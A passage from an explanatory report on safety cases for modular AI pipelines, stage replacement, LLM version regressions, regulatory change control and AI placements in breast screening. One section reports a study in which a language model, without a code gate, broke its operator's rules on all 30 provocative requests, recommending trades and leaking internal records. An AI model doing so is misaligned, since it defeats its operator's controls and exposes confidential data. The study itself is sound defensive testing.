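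Contexts written by different specialists rarely match directly. One module may refer to operating system modes that the specialists who wrote the other know nothing about. Fenn and colleagues suggest asking whether the supporting claim is sufficient in the context of the module that relies on it, and whether all the assumptions can be true at once. They acknowledge that showing this is complex and needs more work.

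In the mission-computer trial, Fenn and colleagues had to find every dependency between the modules, because a contract cannot cover a dependency that nobody has noticed. They searched by hand, which was adequate for the level of assurance they needed, but they say that higher-risk systems would need a more formal method. The arguments for individual modules often contained only guarantees about how the module behaves, with no claims about safety. The safety argument for the whole system took shape only once the modules were connected. A supplier can therefore guarantee how its module behaves without knowing what hazards the finished aircraft will face, but someone else has to make the safety argument.

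The group also found that having many modules made the argument hard to follow, and it restricted which modules could refer to one another. It warns that changes to a small system may cost too little to justify a modular safety case.

### Templates for AI systems

Researchers at CSIRO have adapted the idea to AI. Their paper, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviews 112 studies and proposes templates, which are partly finished arguments that a team completes with its own claims and evidence. A team can use them, for example, to compare a system with an older one or to show that an estimated risk is below a set limit.

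The templates address three weaknesses that the review found in existing AI safety cases. Many cases claim that a system is no worse than some baseline without showing that the baseline was safe. Many don't specify how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence should be. At most about 10% of the studies link their claims to monitoring after the system goes into use. Each completed template must therefore state its comparisons and thresholds, its standards for evidence, and the events that require a new check.

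These requirements are useful, but some of the example arguments move too quickly from parts to whole. One concerns a document-evaluation system with four layers: policy, testing, access controls and monitoring. The argument is that the system is acceptable because each layer meets its own criteria and someone has verified the interfaces. This is the inference that Kelly warned about, unless "verified the interfaces" includes checking how the layers affect one another.

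The template for barriers has a similar weakness. Its argument, labelled deductive, is that human review provides a second line of defence if an automated filter fails. The conclusion follows only if the safeguards are independent, so a team using the template should have to supply evidence of how the reviewers perform on cases the filter missed.

### Putting a number on confidence

A safety case usually mixes measurements with expert judgements, which makes it hard to say how strong the whole argument is. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Jessica Kelly and colleagues (2026) calculate this with subjective logic. The method divides a person's opinion of each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations in favour of a claim and s against it,

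- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

More observations reduce the uncertainty. If the alert team's classifier labels 95 of 100 test alerts correctly, the belief in its labels is 0.93, the disbelief 0.05 and the uncertainty 0.02.

Different rules then combine these opinions at each level of the argument: one for when a conclusion needs all of its supporting claims, another for when any one of them is enough, and a third for when several pieces of evidence support the same claim. Each step from evidence to conclusion also has its own opinion, because good evidence may still be a poor reason for a particular conclusion.

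In a worked example, Herd and colleagues assign belief values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to three pieces of evidence. The resulting belief in the main claim is 0.74, with a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even when they assume complete belief in all three, belief in the main claim reaches only 0.86, because the steps of the argument are also uncertain. The example uses illustrative values to show how the calculation works, so it can't establish whether the results are accurate.

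As with the two checks, the weak point is independence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for combining claims and accumulating evidence assume independent sources, and that this assumption is often false, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. If two reports describe the same 100 test alerts and the team counts them as separate evidence, the uncertainty falls from 0.02 to 0.01 even though the team has learned nothing new. Subjective logic includes an averaging rule for dependent evidence, but the team has to notice the dependence before it can choose that rule.

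The method is probably most useful for finding which step adds the most uncertainty. A single score of 0.74 is harder to use, because the calculation doesn't determine how much belief is enough.

### A safety case for the alert team

When the invented team matches the modules' claims to build its own case, it has to address the risk that an unusually good router will raise the share of unfamiliar cases the analysts receive above their 85% limit. Keeping the router within a range would be impractical because the range is so narrow. The router would have to send between 95% and about 95.6% of familiar alerts to the classifier.

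Separate guarantees for the analysts, 90% for familiar alerts and 70% for unfamiliar ones, are better because they hold for any mix of cases. On a day with 800 familiar and 200 unfamiliar alerts, the contracts together guarantee an average of at least 906.8 right answers.

The team should claim somewhat less than this, because test results have margins of error. The classifier's 98% could really be 97%. The analysts' 70% comes from about 150 planted cases a month and could really be 63%. At those lower rates, the pipeline would get about 887 of 1,000 alerts right, including 113 of the 200 unfamiliar ones. The table treats the other rates as exact.

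| Invented module | Claim | Main evidence | What it needs from other modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pipeline | At least 88% of alerts and 56% of unfamiliar alerts are right, on average | The sum over the four routes | All the claims below |
| Router | At least 95% of familiar alerts go to the classifier and 90% of unfamiliar ones to the analysts | Tests on attack types left out of its training | The same list of attacks as the classifier |
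| Classifier | At least 97% of labels on familiar alerts are right | A labelled sample | The router's rate of wrongly passed alerts |
| Analysts | At least 90% of findings on familiar alerts and 63% on unfamiliar ones are right | Planted cases | At most 250 cases a day |
| Interactions | The rates above still hold when the stages work together | End-to-end tests, daily counts and tests on the router's misses | The log format and version records |

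The interactions module needs the most thought, and the railway standard's categories help to fill it in. The router passes alerts to the classifier, which is an intended interaction, and the team has to show that both have the same list of attacks. The classifier's label then reaches an analyst. That connection is also intended, but it can have an unintended effect on the analyst's finding, so the module needs evidence that analysts record a finding before they see the label.

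The case for the whole should also cover the analysts' workload. They already have 245 cases a day, including audit and planted cases. If the router improved to catch 95% of unfamiliar alerts, the total would rise to 255, which is over the limit. Testing the router and the analysts separately would not reveal this problem.

Mistakes that the router and the analysts share are harder to find. The random audit relies on analysts to notice unfamiliar alerts that the router wrongly passed to the classifier. But those alerts got through because they resemble familiar ones, and the resemblance may mislead the analysts as well. If analysts recognise only 35% of these alerts instead of the expected 70%, the audit will find half as many of the router's mistakes as the team expects. To measure the analysts' recognition rate, the team can run stored examples of the left-out attack types through the router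 and plant the ones it passes to the classifier among the analysts' cases.

The module also needs an end-to-end test, which is practical for this pipeline. Because about 9% of the pipeline's answers are wrong, about 810 alerts with known causes are enough to measure its overall accuracy to within two percentage points. Measuring its accuracy on unfamiliar alerts to within five points would take another 360 alerts of that kind. About 500 of all these alerts would reach the analysts, which is two full days of work at their maximum workload. Testing the stages separately saves much more work when failures have to be very rare.

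The team still has to decide whether 56% on unfamiliar alerts is good enough, and the top module should state the required level and who set it. Comparing the pipeline with the classifier alone is a poor substitute for a required level, because the classifier gets all of those alerts wrong and is easy to beat.

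## Replacing a stage without breaking the pipeline

Suppose a supplier offers the hypothetical security team a new router that catches 95% of unfamiliar alerts, up from 90%. But the new router sends only 85% of familiar alerts to the classifier, down from 95%.

| Invented example | Old router | New router, analysts as accurate as before | New router, analysts five points less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
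| Alerts sent to the analysts | 220 | 310 | 310 |
| Right answers on familiar alerts | 780.8 | 774.4 | 768.4 |
| Right answers on unfamiliar alerts | 126 | 133 | 123.5 |
| Total right answers | 906.8 | 907.4 | 891.9 |

If the analysts stay as accurate as before, the team gets 0.6 more answers right a day but has to do 90 more investigations. It gains seven right answers on unfamiliar alerts and loses 6.4 by moving 80 familiar alerts from the classifier to the analysts. A fall of 0.2 percentage points in the analysts' accuracy would cancel the gain. If their accuracy falls by five points, the total drops well below the old one, and the pipeline gets fewer unfamiliar alerts right than before, even though the router was bought for those alerts.

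The team could find this out before release by checking the contracts. The analysts' contract covers at most 250 cases a day, but the new router would bring their total to 335, including 25 audit and planted cases. The new router also breaks the router's contract, which guarantees that at least 95% of familiar alerts go to the classifier. The team has no evidence that the analysts' accuracy would hold above their limit, although it wouldn't necessarily fall.

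### Better parts, worse whole

The alert team's problem shows up in a simple count of cases, but other kinds of entanglement are harder to see. Wu and colleagues studied a system in which a depth model compares images from a pair of cameras to estimate how far away everything is, and separate detectors use those estimates to find cars and pedestrians. They replaced the depth model with a more accurate one and retrained the detectors on its output. They tried two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet.

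| Measure | Old depth model | New depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Depth model's error, all distances (lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Depth model's error within 20 metres | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| Depth model's error beyond 20 metres | about 1.1 | about 1.2 |
| Car detection, Point-RCNN (higher is better) | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Car detection, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrian detection, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
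| Pedestrian detection, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The new depth model did better on average because it was better at close range. It was worse beyond 20 metres, and most of the cars were fairly far away, so car detection got worse with both designs.

Pedestrian detection got worse for a different reason. The test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth estimates were better, yet Point-RCNN's score fell by almost seven points. Its training data also included distant pedestrians, and the new model's noisier estimates of them probably made it harder for the detector to learn to recognise pedestrians. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, both designs did better with the new depth model than with the old one. Even then, Point-RCNN scored only 34.20, no better than it had with the old depth model and the full training data.

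To separate these causes, Wu and colleagues divide up the final stage's loss, which is its average penalty for mistakes. Let L be the loss of the trained detector and L* the lowest loss that any system could reach. Then

L − L* = (L₁ − L*) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L − L₂)

where L₁ is the lowest loss that any detector could reach using this depth model, and L₂ is the lowest that a detector of the chosen design could reach.

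- **Upstream error** (L₁ − L*) grows if the new depth model is worse at something the detector needs, such as distant cars. Only a different depth model can reduce it.
- **Approximation error** (L₂ − L₁) grows if using the new estimates well takes a more complicated detector than the design allows.
- **Estimation error** (L − L₂) grows if the detector now needs more training data, or better training, than it gets.

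An upstream error probably caused the fall in car detection, and one of the other two types of error probably caused the fall in pedestrian detection. This is why retraining the later stage, the usual remedy, doesn't always work.

When two models feed a third, the upstream error also depends on how the two models' outputs combine. If their mistakes cancel out, correcting one model leaves the other's mistakes with nothing to offset them. An improved model may also start making the same predictions as the other, so the third model loses an independent source of information. In the alert pipeline, a new classifier trained on the threat reports that the analysts already read could be more accurate than the old one and still add less to what they know.

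### Faults that no single stage owns

When a team wants to improve a pipeline, the stage with the most visible mistakes may be the wrong one to replace. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studies a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists words for what it detects in the image, a language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without access to the image, and a reranker picks the best one.

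One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. All three stages contributed to the error. The detector proposed the word with a low score, the language model built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. In another case, correcting a mistake made the caption worse. The detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. With the word list corrected, the language model gave a teddy bear in glasses such a low probability that it wrote about a person instead.

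Nushi and colleagues tested improvements before building them. They paid online workers to correct one stage's output by hand, fed the corrections back into the pipeline, and had workers rate the final captions. At the start, 57.8% of captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector alone raised this to 68.0%, and correcting the language model alone raised it to 59.3%. Correcting the reranker alone raised it the most, to 73.6%, although the system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. Correcting all three stages gave 86.9%, and the exercise cost $1,850 for 1,000 images. Before paying for a new router, the alert team could do something similar by having senior analysts correct the current router's choices on a sample of alerts.

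The more common method, removing one part at a time, can miss a part's value. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) tried it on a system of AI agents that operates a phone. Removing the division of work between agents lowered the system's score by 26.1 percentage points. Removing any other single component made no significant difference, although those components together added 11.7 points. Someone who only tested them one by one might have concluded that none was worth keeping.

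### Updates that people have to relearn

People adapt to the software they work with, so an update can make their experience misleading. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) with an online game in which an AI assistant helped players judge whether objects were defective. The assistant was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a learnable pattern, such as failing on blue squares. Accepting a right suggestion earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could also have the game compute the right answer, which earned nothing. Someone who accepted every suggestion would therefore break even, so players could earn money only by learning when the assistant failed.

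Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did better if the update removed old mistakes without adding new ones. If it added mistakes on objects where players had learned to trust the assistant, they did worse than players whose assistant stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn the pattern of mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score for updates:

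C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

In a test on predicting deaths in hospital, a new model trained on 5,000 examples was clearly better overall than the older one trained on 200, but it was right on only 40% of the cases the older model got right. Penalizing new mistakes during training made updates more compatible with the older model, and the first gains in compatibility caused little loss of performance.

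A dangerous update can still have a high score. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions about elderly patients. A new version raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but its mistakes are about elderly patients. Even if the old version made none of these mistakes, C is 0.93/0.95, or about 98%. A team should therefore calculate the score separately for the kinds of case that people no longer check carefully.

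People don't always notice that they need to relearn. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting an AI system after an update had made it worse. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports that teams' performance eventually returns to its earlier level, but only as people revise their expectations.

Users may take a while to adjust their expectations of the AI after a stage is replaced. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people learned after each of 30 tasks whether an AI had been right, then estimated how often it would be right in future. They left their estimate unchanged 67.3% of the time. This figure probably overstates how often their beliefs stayed the same, because some may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider. The experiment didn't involve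 any updates to the AI, so it is only indirect evidence about replacing a stage.

The alert team's analysts have some protection because they record a finding before they see the classifier's label. A new classifier can still affect what they do after seeing the label, so the team should tell them about the update and show them examples of its new mistakes.

### The same problem with newer models

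Safe replacement matters more when a stage uses a language model, because makers replace their models often and a team that rents one may have to switch when the old version is withdrawn. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by putting each of 900 test questions to each model 50 times. The table counts a question as better or worse only if the model's success rate on it changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

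| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score, in points | Questions clearly better | Questions clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

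Every upgrade made the answers to some questions clearly worse, even where the average score rose. In the last row, the fall of 3.9 points shrank to 0.04 when Xu and Wu used a more lenient scoring rule that forgave small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not have noticed any decline, but a program expecting an exact format would have been affected.

Replacing a stage is difficult partly because developers build a pipeline around the model they have. *La Agente Óptima* (2026), which describes AI agents for running laboratory experiments, reports that GPT-5.4's early failures shaped the agents' instructions and tool descriptions, and that this may partly explain why GPT-5.4 later did well in a comparison of models. A specialised design can do poorly with a new model. In *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research assistants, a simple general-purpose agent improved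 from 16.3% to 41.1% on one set of coding tasks when GPT-5 replaced o3. A more customised agent scored 3.6% with GPT-5 and 11.7% with Claude Sonnet 4, although the margins of error on those two figures overlap.

Choosing the best model for each stage doesn't solve this. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) tested that approach in a pipeline that designs optical chips. The pipeline's overall success rate did not improve, and the stage that selects components did worse than when any single model ran every stage. The paper suggests that models name and structure things differently, which can disrupt the next stage without causing an error message. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a similar problem in a research assistant that groups can run themselves. Its developers could add a model from the same family without changing the surrounding software, but a model from a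 different family required changes.

Editing a stage's instructions is also a replacement, and it can do as much damage as changing the model. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran mathematics problems through pipelines in which each stage saw only the previous stage's message, and measured how much accuracy was lost compared with letting every stage also see the original problem. With one small open model, gemma-3-12B, rewriting a single stage's instructions raised this loss from 4.5 points to 36.5. The instructions that produced the 36.5-point loss asked for a list of the quantities in the problem. Asking the stage to keep "every relationship stated between them" as well cut the loss to 7.0 points.

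If only one stage could see the original problem again, it had to be the stage after the one that dropped information. On one of the two problem sets, showing it to the stage before was worse than doing nothing for all seven models tested. The models were small, but the newest ones still lost between 10 and 37 points on the same problems. These experimental results support giving the alert team's analysts the full log record.

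### What can survive a change of model

Some guarantees carry over to a new model because they never depended on the old one. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, built an agent that writes investment briefings about 25 Korean companies. Ordinary code chooses the facts, matches each question to the right company and checks the finished answer. The language model only writes the answer. If the answer fails the check, the code substitutes one built from a template.

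Ahn and Kim ran the agent 270 times, using three models from different companies. All 270 runs passed the code-controlled checks, which covered the agent's records, source links, follow-up questions, leaks of internal data and advice to buy or sell. But 72 runs failed a check on the model's part of the work, such as citing the chosen facts or following the required structure. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed every check in 66% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 69% and GPT-4.1 mini in 86%. So a team could replace the model and keep the rules in force, but the quality of the answers would change.

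They then kept Claude Sonnet 4 and removed the gate, the code that checks each answer before it reaches the reader. The model still had all the rules in its instructions, yet it broke them in all 30 answers to requests designed to provoke a violation, though in none of the 90 answers to ordinary requests. Half of the 30 recommended buying or selling, and half leaked internal records. Like the gate, a separate filter used in its place let no violations through, but it blocked 28 of the 30 provocative requests and four ordinary ones. With the gate, every request got a usable answer.

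These models are old, and a newer one might follow its instructions better. With the gate, nobody has to test this each time the model changes. But the gate covers only rules that code can check, and Ahn and Kim did not assess the quality of the briefings.

### A procedure for replacing a stage

For everything that code can't guarantee, the team needs evidence about the new stage in its new surroundings. A sensible order is to start with the cheapest checks:

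1. Check the new stage's contract against the old one and against the limits of the stages around it.
2. Replay old cases through the new stage.
3. Run the new stage in parallel with the old one on live cases, without acting on its output.
4. Test the whole pipeline end to end.
5. Release the new stage to a small share of cases, then to more.
6. Keep the old stage ready to take over again.

The team should also follow these steps when someone else makes the change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a provider's new model version can bypass an organisation's change control because nobody inside it changed anything. It proposes suspending the affected agent until that agent passes its checks again. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed and recording it with every decision, so that a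 team at least knows which version it was using.

A new stage passes the contract check if it assumes no more and guarantees no less than the old one. The new router fails, but the team needn't reject it yet. They could adjust the router's threshold to defer about 225 alerts a day, which leaves room for the audit and planted cases. If the router still catches more than 90% of unfamiliar alerts at that setting, it is probably better than the old one.

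Old assumptions need checking even if a stage hasn't changed. In the Ariane 5 accident, software reused from Ariane 4 failed while converting a 64-bit number to 16 bits. Jaradat and colleagues suggest labelling each piece of safety evidence with the version of everything used to produce it. A program can then list the evidence that a change has made out of date. For the new router, the list would include the analysts' measured accuracy, because they achieved it on cases the old router chose.

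Replaying about 200 stored familiar alerts would be enough to expose the new router's main weakness, since it would send about 170 of them to the classifier instead of 190. The team should examine each new mistake as well as the total. It can't count on predicting these mistakes, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that reliably predicts which answers a new model version will get wrong.

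A stage built on a language model should also be run several times on each case, because its answers vary. Xu and Wu cite a study of smaller models in which running each case only once missed 42% of the cases that had really changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds a reason to check format and rules separately from correctness. In its small manual test of Claude models, one newer version wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, and another version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python.

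However, the stored cases include the true cause only for alerts that someone investigated, and nobody investigates most of the alerts that the old router sent to the classifier. If the new router would defer one of these uninvestigated alerts, the replay can't show whether that decision is correct. The random audit helps by providing 20 investigated examples a day.

Running the new router in parallel with the old one for a day of live alerts would show it deferring 310 cases instead of 220. It would also identify the 90 or more alerts that only the new router would defer. The analysts have room for about five extra cases a day, so they could investigate a random sample of those alerts over a few weeks. This step is safe because nothing depends on the new router yet, but that also means it can't show how the analysts would cope with the extra work.

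**End-to-end testing.** Only a test in which the analysts handle the new caseload can show this. The team would need about 6,400 alerts with known causes for each router to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in total accuracy from 90.7% to 89.2%. Measuring the analysts' accuracy directly takes fewer cases, about 1,200 at each workload to detect a five-point fall, but at 310 cases a day the heavier workload alone would still take about four days. Counting the cases first takes far less work.

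**Gradual release.** The team might send a random 5% of alerts through the new router and the rest through the old one. The analysts would then get about 225 deferred cases a day, or 250 with the audit and planted ones. A 10% release would put them over their limit. The 5% trial could reveal software faults and strange routing decisions, but it would probably miss the most important problem here, the effect of a heavier workload on the analysts' accuracy, because they would hardly notice the extra work. The team therefore has to keep measuring their accuracy as the new router's share grows, and stop the release if accuracy falls.

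Before replacing the router, the team should decide what would make it return to the old one and who can order the return. It should keep the old settings as well as the old software. If the classifier has learned to recognize a new kind of attack since the replacement, the old router's list will be out of date and will no longer match the classifier.

Reverting to the old stage can also break things that work with the new one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. People who have adjusted to the new stage also have to adjust again. Reverting is therefore easiest in the first days after a release, before the analysts and other stages have adapted. If a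 provider may withdraw the older model, the team also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on that provider, such as temporarily sending more cases to people.

### What regulators require

A manufacturer that replaces part of a regulated product may need permission as well as evidence. In the United States, makers of medical devices can get some changes to their AI software reviewed in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that such a plan describe:

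- the changes that the maker intends to make
- how it will develop, validate and introduce them
- what effect they are likely to have

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. For example, a maker might plan to retrain an image classifier every year on new scans and release it only if it passes a fixed set of tests. Guidance issued in August 2025 also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

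The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives the EU AI Act's explanation of a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A system should count as new if its intended purpose changes, or if a change such as a new operating system or software architecture may affect its compliance with the Act. It should then go through a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the legal requirements. For systems that continue to learn during use, changes in performance don't count as substantial if the provider decided on them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

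The recital doesn't settle whether replacing one stage of a pipeline is a substantial modification. A new router that keeps to the old contract may leave the system's compliance unaffected, but one that overloads the people responsible for oversight might affect it. The EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the substantial modification rules in practice.

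Under both sets of rules, a maker benefits from deciding in advance what it may change and how it will test the result. A stage's contract can supply part of that plan. The new depth model that Wu and colleagues tried would have passed a test of its own average accuracy, so the plan also needs tests of the whole system.

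## Breast screening: one pipeline with AI in different places

The alert team is invented, but breast screening programmes have tried similar arrangements of people and software on hundreds of thousands of women. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). If they disagree, a joint meeting or other radiologists settle the case. The programme then recalls women for further tests if their mammograms still look suspicious.

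Researchers have placed AI at four points in this pipeline:

- sorting mammograms between one reader and two
- replacing the second reader
- deciding the cases it is confident about and referring the rest to people
- raising an alert after a radiologist has judged a mammogram normal

The task is the same in every study, so together they are a practical test of interchangeability, meaning whether evidence from one placement, AI product or country holds for another.

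### Sorting between one reader and two

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI-supported procedure. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. Readers could see the score from the start but turned on the software's marks on the image only at the end. The software failed to score 368 mammograms, which went to standard double reading.

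The last two rows of the table come from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years after a woman's last one.

| MASAI | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
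| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the small rise in recalls could be due to chance. The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. This is good evidence that removing most second readings did little harm. The cancer news site ecancer reported a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the results are not good evidence that AI prevents them.

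The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so its total was 420, compared with 355 in the other group. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally likely to have cancer. The difference of 65 may reflect cancers that would otherwise have come to light more than two years later, cancers that would never have caused harm, or chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial's endpoints included neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

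Radiologists found three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts in each group, so AI did not increase detection of a type that often stays harmless. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade.

Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed readers the risk scores, hoping that knowing cancer was unlikely would lead them to raise fewer false alarms and knowing it was likely would lead them to miss fewer cancers. This uses the effect of rarity on human attention, but it also makes readers' performance depend on the software's scores. Readers did not follow the scores automatically. They were told to recall everyone with a score in roughly the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of this group.

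### Replacing the second reader

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, tested AI as a replacement for one of the two readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's results while reading the mammograms, and that a high AI score could send a case to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could therefore compare different combinations of readers on the same women. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

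The radiologists read without AI advice, so automation bias could not affect their first judgements. However, the study could not show how a radiologist would read once there was no second radiologist. Some might become more careful, and others might leave difficult cases to the software.

A larger British test was a retrospective simulation, in which researchers applied the AI to old mammograms and calculated what would have happened. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 115,973 mammograms from five National Health Service (NHS) screening services and a Google AI system. Replacing the second reader with the AI would have cut reading time by 32% and increased detection by 17.7%. But nobody had recalled and tested the women whom only the AI flagged, so the researchers had to infer from later diagnoses which of them had a cancer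 that further tests would have found.

The EDITH trial should give better evidence. The NHS has begun recruiting for it and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes it as a test at 30 sites of whether software can replace the second reader. The programme will run for three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), so results on interval cancers are probably a long way off.

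### Deciding the confident cases

The designs so far have at least one radiologist read every mammogram, but in decision referral the AI classifies some mammograms alone. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, gave an AI system two thresholds. The system classified mammograms scoring below the lower threshold as normal and those scoring above the upper one as suspicious, and referred the rest to a radiologist.

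This was another retrospective simulation. The table gives results for 82,851 mammograms from two German sites that had supplied no training data.

| Simulated reader | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist overall, but the two together were better than either alone, because the AI outperformed radiologists on cases where it was confident. It correctly classified 63% of mammograms as normal without referring them. A programme could choose other thresholds. With one pair, the system cleared 73.8% of mammograms and caught about as many cancers as a radiologist. With another, it cleared 44.5% and caught 93.3% of cancers, but raised more false alarms.

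The simulation has two important limits. It included only cancers that double reading had found, so it has no data on cancers that both readers missed. It also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification, right or wrong.

CoDoC applies the deferral rule for a finished model to screening. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a wrapper around an AI product that nobody can modify. The wrapper receives only a confidence score from the product. It uses past cases to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, and defers to the clinicians at scores where they are right more often. Dvijotham and colleagues call this "a modular system design" because the wrapper can be fitted to different products.

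A simulation tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. Double reading with arbitration had caught 67.6% of the cancers and cleared 96.1% of the other women. CoDoC, which deferred some cases to the same double reading, caught 68.3% and cleared 96.9%, with 66% less work for clinicians. The paper's abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the reduction calculated from these figures is about 20%.

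The clinicians' answers came from old records, so a smaller and harder caseload could not affect them. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the setting "hypothetical" in their blog post about the work, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*.

### Alerting after a "normal" reading

PRAIM tested a version of decision referral in real screening, but left every decision to radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the study's 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software, from the company Vara, tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal. It also had what Vara calls a safety net, which showed an alert if a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the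 alert.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The adjustment matters because the 119 radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram. Without the adjustment, recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods of adjustment, but MASAI's random assignment avoids the problem.

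The alerts seem to account for most of the difference in cancer detection between the groups. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would have missed these cancers without the alerts, although the other reader might have caught some.

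Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts they saw, whereas the earlier simulation assumed they would accept them all. Nobody knows yet how many of the rejected alerts were for real cancers. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out by following the women for two to three years.

An AI can also act as an extra reader after both radiologists have finished. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) tested this arrangement in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* and found additional cancers. Adding the extra reader does not reduce the radiologists' reading, and the cases the AI flags need another human review.

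### Which human checks remain

The placements differ most in what happens when the AI gives a cancer a low score.

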